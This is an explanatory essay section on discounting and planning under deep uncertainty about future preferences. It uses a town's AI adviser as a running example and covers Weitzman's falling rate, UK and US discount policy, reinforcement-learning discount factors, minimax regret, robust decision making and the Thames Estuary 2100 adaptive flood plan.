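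The two kinds of discounting are easy to confuse because both can involve a fixed percentage reduction each year. Suppose residents now favour housing over open land by £3 million, but their valuation tends to return to £1 million in favour of open land, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The table compares the best forecast with the figure an AI would get by taking a tenth off today's £3 million each year.

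| Year | Weight on today's deviation from the average | Best forecast of *D* (£ million) | Today's £3 million, shrunk by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 12% | −0.51 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 4% | −0.83 | 0.13 |

The best forecast favours open land from year 14 onwards, while the shrunken figure favours housing in every year. The second AI also wrongly concludes that the choice for year 30 hardly matters, when building homes would cost those residents an average of £830,000.

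A personal assistant can go wrong in the same way. If a user mentions in 2026 that she is vegetarian, the assistant should give that remark less weight in 2036 as evidence of what she wants to eat, but her dinner in 2036 will matter to her as much as tonight's.

### Weitzman's falling rate

Planners may also be unsure which discount rate is right, for instance because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that they should then use lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% and won't change over time.

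1. A pound in year *t* is worth e^(−0.01*t*) today if the rate is 1%, and e^(−0.07*t*) if it is 7%.
2. Its expected value today is the average of these two amounts. For year 100, this is (0.3679 + 0.0009)/2, or 0.1844.
3. The effective rate *R* is the single rate that gives the same answer. Setting e^(−100*R*) equal to 0.1844 gives *R* = −ln(0.1844)/100, or about 1.7%.

| Years ahead | Expected value today of £1 | Effective rate |
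|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96p | 4.0% |
| 10 | 70p | 3.6% |
| 30 | 43p | 2.8% |
| 100 | 18p | 1.7% |
| 200 | 7p | 1.3% |

Weitzman's planner averages a pound's value under each of the two rates, and by year 100 nearly all of that average comes from the 1% case. A planner who averaged the rates themselves would use 4% throughout and value a pound in year 100 at less than 2p. Being unsure of the rate therefore gives distant people more weight, the reverse of what someone who discounts for vagueness would expect.

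In 2004, the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the effective rate rises towards 7% if the planner averages what a pound invested today would grow to, instead of what a later pound is worth today. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by showing that both methods give the same rate once planners adjust for how much a pound is worth in each possible future. That rate falls if changes in the rate are lasting.

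The effective rate falls over time only if differences in the rate persist. Persistence also mattered in the forecasts of residents' tastes. If each year brought an independent draw of 1% or 7%, high and low years would average out over a long future and the effective rate would stay near 4%. OMB (2023), the budget office of the US president, allowed for both lasting and temporary changes in an appendix to its guidance on regulation. Its model combined a slow trend, a random walk with a yearly standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, with a cycle that lost 30% of any deviation each year. On those figures, the trend becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about 44 years. The resulting official rates fell from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s.

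### Planners who may change their minds

How impatient a planner should be is a moral question, so better economic forecasts won't settle it. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), the economist Antony Millner modelled planners who each have a view on this question but admit they might change their minds. When each planner values the future, she takes into account the valuations she might later make. Millner proved that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, however much they disagree about the rate for next year.

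In a simplified version with invented numbers, a patient planner discounts later welfare by 1% a year and an impatient one by 5%. Each has a 2% chance every year of switching to the other's view. To value the future from next year on, a planner averages its value under the views she might hold by then, and discounts the result for one year at her current rate.

| Year | Patient planner's discount for that year | Impatient planner's discount for that year |
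|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

By year 100 each planner has probably changed her mind at least once, so her starting view hardly affects the yearly rate. It still affects the total weight, because she has already applied her initial rate for decades. The patient planner gives welfare in year 100 about 2.5 times as much weight as the impatient one does. The difference would be 62 times if both were certain of their views, but 2.5 times is still enough to make them disagree about an expensive project.

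How much a possible change of mind should count today also depends on what would cause it. Allowing for it is sensible humility if the planner would change her mind because she had heard better arguments, but she has no reason to defer in advance to a change caused by lobbying or an AI's influence.

### When changing tastes act like a lower rate

According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a Columbia University working paper, the value of keeping an environmental asset for people with uncertain tastes is under certain conditions equivalent to a lower discount rate. The oil model of Beltratti and colleagues makes some of those conditions clear. Suppose tastes will change at a known date *T*, and let Γ be the average factor by which the change multiplies the utility of oil. Society is using oil at the right pace when

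utility of one more barrel today = e^(−δ*T*) × Γ × (value of one more barrel at date *T* if tastes had not changed)

where δ is the rate at which society discounts later utility. The discount factor and Γ appear only as a product, so raising Γ has the same effect as lowering δ. The equivalent rate is δ − ln(Γ)/*T*. If δ is 3% and people will on average value oil 20% more from year 10, society should act as if the rate up to that year were 1.2%. If they will on average value it 20% less, the equivalent rate is 5.2%. If a possible rise and a possible fall balance, Γ is 1 and the rate stays at 3%, in line with the earlier result that doubt alone changes nothing.

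The equivalence also requires the change to multiply the utility of every quantity of oil by the same factor. No such simple formula applies in the model of a forest that people value while it stands. A single rise in tastes also lowers the yearly rate less the further off it is. The same 20% rise in year 50 lowers the rate only to 2.6%.

A valuation that keeps growing is closer in effect to a permanently lower discount rate. The Green Book gave health its own rate of 1.5%, on the argument that growing wealth doesn't make health less valuable. Freeman and Groom would instead let the money value of health grow, by default at about 2% a year, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. Under the old 3.5% rate, both methods give health nearly the same present value. They also recommend adjusting relative prices for the environment. An advantage of their method for an AI is that it makes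 the preference forecast explicit. Later surveys can contradict the forecast that "people will value meadows 2% more each year". An AI that used a special low rate for meadows would be making the same forecast, but few people would notice it.

### What experts recommend and governments use

In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked about 200 economists who had written on discounting what long-run rate they recommended. The median, leaving out project risk, was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. Frikk Nesje and colleagues later surveyed philosophers and reported in 2023 that the philosophers and economists supported similar climate policies for different reasons. Freeman and Groom worked on both surveys before reviewing the British rate, so their review isn't wholly independent support for the same figure.

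In their review, Freeman and Groom found the Green Book's 2% growth rate out of date because it was based on the years 1949 to 1999, and they recommended 1.5%. They raised μ to 1.25 and kept δ at 0.5%. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, because the possibility that future people will be much poorer is a reason to save more for them. These figures give a discount rate of 1.875%. After comparing it with bond yields, survey results and foreign guidance, they settled on 2%, plus 1% for the risk of an ordinary project.

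The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported on 5 November. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The old rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. HM Treasury had limited the calculations to 125 years since 2018. The review proposed 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, with a separate analysis of welfare beyond that. £1 million in year 100 counted for about £51,000 today under the old schedule and would count for about £78,000 under the proposed one.

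American agencies use different discount rates for different purposes. The 2023 guidance on regulation replaced rates of 7% for investment and 3% for consumption with a uniform 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, applies 7% when totaling regulatory costs and savings, so an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2027 is counted as $163 million in 2024 terms. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) sets much lower rates, from 1.1% over three years to 2.0% over twenty or more, but these apply to questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not to regulation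 or public investment.

The town's £3 million advantage in year 30 would be worth £1.66 million today at a discount rate of 2% and £0.39 million at 7%. An AI that took its rate from the wrong document could misjudge the present value by a factor of four, even if it predicted correctly what residents want.

### What a discount factor does to an AI agent

Many AI agents learn by maximising a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. Designers often choose the discount factor γ to make learning faster or more stable, not to express a view about later people. The effect of γ depends on how long a step lasts, and the table assumes one step a day.

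| γ per day | Weight on a benefit in one year | Weight on a benefit in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 69% | 0.002% |
| 0.99992 | 97% | 42% |

Only the last row is close to Britain's 3% a year. Suppose an agent with γ at 0.99 manages the town's meadow, and someone offers £10,000 today to park lorries on it, which would do £300,000 of damage that appears a year later. The agent counts the damage as about £7,700 and accepts, even if its forecast of the damage is perfect.

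A fixed planning horizon creates a sharper cutoff. An agent that plans exactly 365 days ahead counts a repair bill due on day 365 in full and ignores one due on day 366, so it gains by delaying costs until just after the cutoff. As described earlier, short horizons weaken an AI's incentive to influence people, but a designer who uses one for that reason should keep the agent away from decisions whose main effects come after the horizon.

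Falling discount rates cause a different problem for an agent that keeps revising its plans. Suppose, under the schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed, that work costing £10 million in year 40 would bring £13 million in year 50. Today, the rate between those years is 2.5%, so the work has to bring at least £12.8 million, and the agent plans to do it. When year 40 arrives, the rate for the next ten years is 3%, which raises the threshold to £13.4 million, and the agent cancels the work even though it has learned nothing new. If the schedule falls because the right rate is uncertain, as in Weitzman's argument, the agent should store the possible rates and update their probabilities, so that it cancels only in response to new information.

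For projects that affect several generations, Freeman and Groom recommend reporting the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI adviser could do the same by listing what it expects each decade's residents to gain or lose and how unsure it is. It could then give the discount rate at which its advice would change, which is about 3.2% for the sewer.

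## How can an AI plan when it cannot put odds on future preferences?

An AI needs some estimate of a benefit before it can discount it or average over its possible sizes. The town's AI has mostly had one, given by a mean, a standard deviation and a rule for how the spread grows. Without these it can still plan, because some choices do well over a wide range of odds, and people can correct other choices as preferences become clearer.

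### When the odds are missing

Planners call this situation *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, uses the term when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still includes values in the definition. By this definition, a town is deeply uncertain if it doesn't know how later residents will value a meadow.

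An AI can sometimes make a decision even when its forecast is imprecise. In the earlier example of two disagreeing population models, the mean of *D* in year 30 lay anywhere from −2 to 5, with a standard deviation of 11, so the AI couldn't rank ordinary flats against the meadow. But the movable homes, which cost £1 million more than ordinary flats, are worth between £2.5 million and £6.3 million, leaving discounting aside. They beat both alternatives at every mean in the range, so the AI can choose them without deciding which population model to believe.

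The AI has to notice that its forecast is imprecise. A language model will usually give a probability when asked, however weak the evidence. The AI can check by repeating the forecast with different data and models. If its estimates of the chance that residents will prefer open land run from 20% to 60%, it should report that range and find out whether the best choice changes within it.

### Two rules that do without odds

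Now suppose the AI has no probabilities, only three valuations that later residents might have. They might value housing at £10 million more than open land, the same, or £10 million less. The flexible design is the movable homes. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| Choice | Housing worth 10 more | Equal value | Open land worth 10 more | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
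| Build ordinary flats | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Leave the land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flexible design | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

*Maximin*, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose worst possible result is best. Here that means leaving the land. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. If housing turns out to be worth 10 more, leaving the land has a regret of 10 and the flexible design has a regret of 1. The flexible design's regret is never more than 1, so minimax regret selects it.

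Maximin compares options only by their worst results. It would select leaving the land even if housing might be worth £1 billion more and the flexible design cost only £1. It also depends on information that *D* doesn't contain. The table assumes that residents with a meadow would be equally well off in all three futures. Suppose instead that residents with flats would be equally well off in all three. Building then yields 0 in every future, leaving the land yields −10, 0 or 10, and the flexible design yields −1, −1 or 9. Maximin selects the flats, although *D* has not changed. Minimax regret still selects the flexible design, because it compares options only within the same future.

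Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a developer offers a tower that would yield 25 if residents want housing, −5 if they are indifferent and −30 if they want open land. The tower's largest regret is 30, so the rule rejects it. But the tower raises the best possible result in the future where residents want housing from 10 to 25. The largest regret is now 16 for the flexible design and 15 for ordinary flats, so the rule switches to the flats. A developer who understood this could submit the tower just to get the flats approved.

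Both rules also discard whatever the AI knows about the odds. The flexible design has a higher expected value than leaving the land as it is if the chance that residents will want housing is above 10%, and a higher expected value than ordinary flats if the chance that they will want open land is above 10%. The AI may be able to judge whether each chance is above 10% even if it can't say whether it is 20% or 50%.

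Deciding which futures to list takes judgment, but it requires much less evidence than deciding that one of them has a 23% chance. That holds even if, as some statisticians would argue, nobody really plans without probabilities because leaving a future off the list treats it as impossible.

### How caution can hasten the loss of a species

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg wrote that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. This dislike of unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*, and maximin is an extreme form of it. *Optimal management of biodiversity preservation* finds that ambiguity aversion can work against conservation, contrary to what one might expect.

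In the paper's model, a producer such as a farmer sells the more valuable of two species and can pay to keep the other in case it becomes more valuable later. When she knows the odds, keeping both is worthwhile more often if their values vary more, as with the town's option. Ambiguity aversion makes keeping both worthwhile less often. In one simulation, a farmer who knew the odds would keep both species in about 44% of the possible combinations of their present values. The share fell to 26% with some ambiguity aversion and to 16% with more.

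This happens because an ambiguity-averse farmer acts as if each species' value grew at the rate

m − σ(1 − 2c)

where *m* is the average growth rate of its value and σ is its volatility. The number *c* is 0.5 for someone indifferent to ambiguity and lower for someone averse to it. Take two species whose values both grow by 5% a year on average, one with a volatility of 10% and the other 30%. At *c* = 0.4, the farmer acts as if the first grew by 3% a year and the second shrank by 1%. She is more likely to give up the second, although its large swings are what could make it worth keeping.

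Subsidies also become less effective. A 20% subsidy combined with a limit on harvesting cut the share of cases in which the farmer abandoned one species from about 31% to 17%, but the same subsidy reduced the likelihood of abandonment by only 2.4% when the farmer was ambiguity-averse. The paper suggests that policymakers should remove sources of ambiguity, for instance by avoiding abrupt rule changes, instead of only raising payments.

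The general public may lean the other way, according to the paper, because it sees extinction as a loss rather than a failed investment. An AI's caution will likewise depend on what it treats as the starting point. If it counts the £1 million for movable homes as a certain loss and the later choice as an uncertain gain, it will reject the homes, as it would under maximin.

### Testing a plan against many futures

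Lempert, Popper and Bankes look for a *robust* plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, judged by "the many value systems held by different parties to the decision". They want to avoid relying on a best guess or a single worst case. Their method, *robust decision making*, works in a loop.

1. People list the actions available now, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they would judge the results, and the ways in which all these might be related.
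2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds to millions of possible futures.
3. For each future, it calculates how far the plan falls short of the best alternative.
4. People and the computer search for the futures in which a promising plan fails, and work out what those futures have in common.
5. People revise the plan to deal with those conditions, then test it again.

The town could apply this to its site. Suppose *D* could be any whole number from −20 to 20, and moving the homes, which was free in the earlier examples, could cost any whole number of millions from £0 to £15 million. This gives 656 possible futures. The town counts a plan as failing if it falls more than £5 million short of the better of ordinary flats and the meadow.

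| Plan | Futures in which it fails | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flats | 240 (37%) | Residents prefer open land by at least £6 million |
| Leave the land | 240 (37%) | Residents prefer housing by at least £6 million |
| Movable homes | 176 (27%) | Residents prefer open land by at least £5 million and moving the homes costs at least £5 million |
| Movable homes with a capped moving cost | 0 | Never, within these futures |

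The last plan is a revision of the third. Once the test shows that the cost of moving the homes is the weak point, the town could pay a contractor another £1 million today to guarantee that moving them will never cost more than £3 million. The plan then falls short by at most £5 million.

The percentages in the table depend on which futures were included, so they are not probabilities. Adding more futures in which residents love housing would lower the failure rate of ordinary flats without making them a better choice. The conditions in the last column are more useful because the council can investigate them, for example by getting quotes for moving the homes.

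Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for people on different sides of the debate. They found no robust fixed policy, but did better with a "safety valve" policy, which sets an environmental milestone and relaxes it if meeting it proves too expensive. They then looked for the futures in which this policy did worst and compared its expected regret there with that of its best rival. Probabilities come back in at this last step, when planners ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for the rival to become the better choice.

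### Deciding in advance when to change course

The safety valve adapts to what happens, but somebody has to decide what to monitor and when to act. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a way to make these decisions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example.

1. Planners set a minimum standard, such as a level of flood safety.
2. For each possible action, they work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet the standard. This is its *tipping point*.
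3. They estimate when those conditions will arrive in many different scenarios. The result is a rough "sell-by date", such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.
4. They draw a map of which actions can follow which. It looks like a metro map, with stations where a plan can switch from one line to another.
5. They choose the first actions, along with any preparations needed to keep later ones available.
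6. They pick *signposts*, which are facts to monitor, and *triggers*, the values of those facts at which the next action should start.

In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the rest of the century in every climate scenario, and C would do so in all scenarios but one. B would last only about five years. Starting with C is risky but reasonable if it is cheaper and planners can still switch when the bad scenario arrives. A pathway sets the conditions for taking the next step, unlike a carbon budget, which fixes a total years ahead.

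Triggers have to allow for how long the next action takes. If the council needs two years to decide and a contractor needs three to move the homes, a trigger that goes off when residents already want the meadow back is five years late.

The evidence that this method works is still limited. Haasnoot and colleagues applied it on paper to a real planning problem, and they describe this as a first source of evidence. They cite an earlier point that nobody can prove a long-term planning method in the short term, or by watching a single plan unfold without a competing plan for comparison.

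### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences provide a longer test. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has followed an adaptive plan called Thames Estuary 2100 since 2012. The plan benefits 1.42 million people, and the agency reviews it every five years and updates it every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates that close against dangerous tides. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's main thresholds. The agency aims to finish each set of works before the estuary reaches the relevant threshold.

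| Threshold | Work to finish first |
|---|---|
| The barrier closes more than 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls upstream |
| The water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend | Raise the walls downstream |
| The water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls again |

The barrier needs time for maintenance between closures. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave it open on more high tides, so raising them would extend its useful life. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come sooner but the required heights stay the same.

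The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier. The agency could upgrade the barrier now, set aside four areas of marsh to store flood water and upgrade the barrier later, or build a new barrier with one set of gates at either of two sites downstream. These four options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The other three add a second set of gates and locks for ships, either at one of the new sites or at the existing barrier. They are too expensive to justify now, though the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

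In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured two of the options. Its first full review, published in 2023, found that the options' costs and benefits had moved closer together, so the agency kept every option open, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option has to be working by 2070. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all the options, and demand for land in the estuary is very high.

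The update history of the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, because the gates close more often than expected. According to the report, closures should reach 50 a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, so work might have to start between 2020 and 2030, well before the 2040 deadline for choosing an option. Counting closures revealed the problem, but perhaps too late for the options that take longest to build.

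### Do these methods treat values as uncertain?

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* points out that deep uncertainty includes uncertainty about how to value outcomes, so a thorough analysis should try several sets of weights on those outcomes. Haasnoot and colleagues also write that people's preferences and how they evaluate a plan may change over time.

The RAND study partly did this by judging each policy on four measures. Some covered only rich countries and others the whole world, and some gave weight to the environment. In 2017 Julianne Quinn and colleagues compared different ways of stating the aims for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which generate electricity, supply farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Operating rules designed to minimise average flood damage increased the risk of a catastrophic flood in return for more electricity. Anyone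 testing only that version of the aims could have missed this.

Such tests usually draw on values that somebody holds now, but later residents may hold different ones. Suppose the town gives each of three plans a score out of 10 for homes and another for nature.

| Plan | Homes | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the whole site | 8 | 2 |
| Build on half | 6 | 5 |
| Keep the meadow | 1 | 9 |

A plan's total is the weighted average of its scores, with weight *w* on nature and 1 − *w* on homes. Suppose a survey finds that today's residents put between 20% and 50% of the weight on nature. Within that range, building on the whole site is at most 0.5 points behind the best plan, while building on half can be 1 point behind, so minimax regret selects the whole site. If the AI also tests weights up to 90%, building on the whole site can be 5.6 points behind and building on half only 3.1, so the rule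 selects half, even if no current resident puts 90% of the weight on nature.

Under the Thames plan, the Environment Agency monitors the sea much more closely than what people want from the river. It tracks population, homes, businesses, wildlife habitat, the condition of the defences, climate projections, government policy and scientific guidance, among other things, but none of these directly measures residents' preferences. The agency says councils are due to work with communities on visions for their riversides by 2030, which could provide some evidence. That evidence may matter a good deal for the barrier, because the four options are so close on costs and benefits that a modest change in how much people value marshes or an open river could decide between them.

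### What an AI could add

Lempert and colleagues gave people and computers different jobs. People notice patterns and know things that are hard to put into numbers, but they also neglect inconvenient facts. Computers can follow long chains of assumptions and search for counterexamples to ideas people favor.

A language model could now help with some of the human work too. It could write the complaint that a resident of 2056 might make about each plan, then turn that complaint into a set of weights to test. This would be an easy way to find values that nobody on the council holds, though it would miss concerns that don't exist yet.

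Whoever chooses the futures and options also has some power over the result, as the developer's tower showed. The AI should therefore publish its lists and let residents add to them. It should also report whether its recommendation would change if any one option or future were removed.

An AI can also do the monitoring, reading consultation responses as they arrive instead of every five years. Greater Cambridge's summarising tool already does part of this. The number of people for and against a plan is useful, but a reason nobody gave before may be more useful, since it could mean the AI's model leaves out something people have begun to care about.

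### Signposts for a change in preferences

A tide gauge measures the water directly, whereas most evidence about preferences has more than one explanation. The town's AI would need several signposts.

| Signpost | Possible change in preferences | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The same people answer the same survey question differently over several years | Residents have changed their minds | Misread questions, or a change in the site itself |
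| New residents and young adults answer differently from older residents | Replacement will shift the town's preferences | The young may change their views as they age |
| Homes beside open land rise in price compared with similar homes elsewhere | People value open land more | A new school or rail link nearby |
| More people use the meadow | Residents have come to value it | Good weather, or the closure of another park |
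| The AI's forecasts keep missing in the same direction | The model leaves out something people care about | Bad data, or a run of chance events |

Price and use are weak evidence of preferences on their own, since a meadow may matter to people who rarely visit it and can't afford to live beside it. A real change in preferences is more likely if several signposts with different weaknesses move together.

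The AI also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose 60% of residents support housing and none of them ever changes their mind. A yearly survey of 400 people will still show support of 55% or lower about once every 43 years by chance. Over 30 years, a trigger set at 55% has about an even chance of causing a false alarm. Requiring two low surveys in a row reduces that chance to under 2%, but delays the response to a real change by a year.

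If the AI also advises residents, the signposts may partly reflect its influence on them, so the town should have someone else run the surveys.

A preference trigger could require the council to hold a new consultation within six months and to pause any irreversible work until the consultation ends. It shouldn't start or cancel construction by itself, because evidence about preferences is much noisier than a water level. The council should set this rule before it knows which way preferences will move. Otherwise, whichever side likes the current plan will be tempted to dismiss each new survey as noise.
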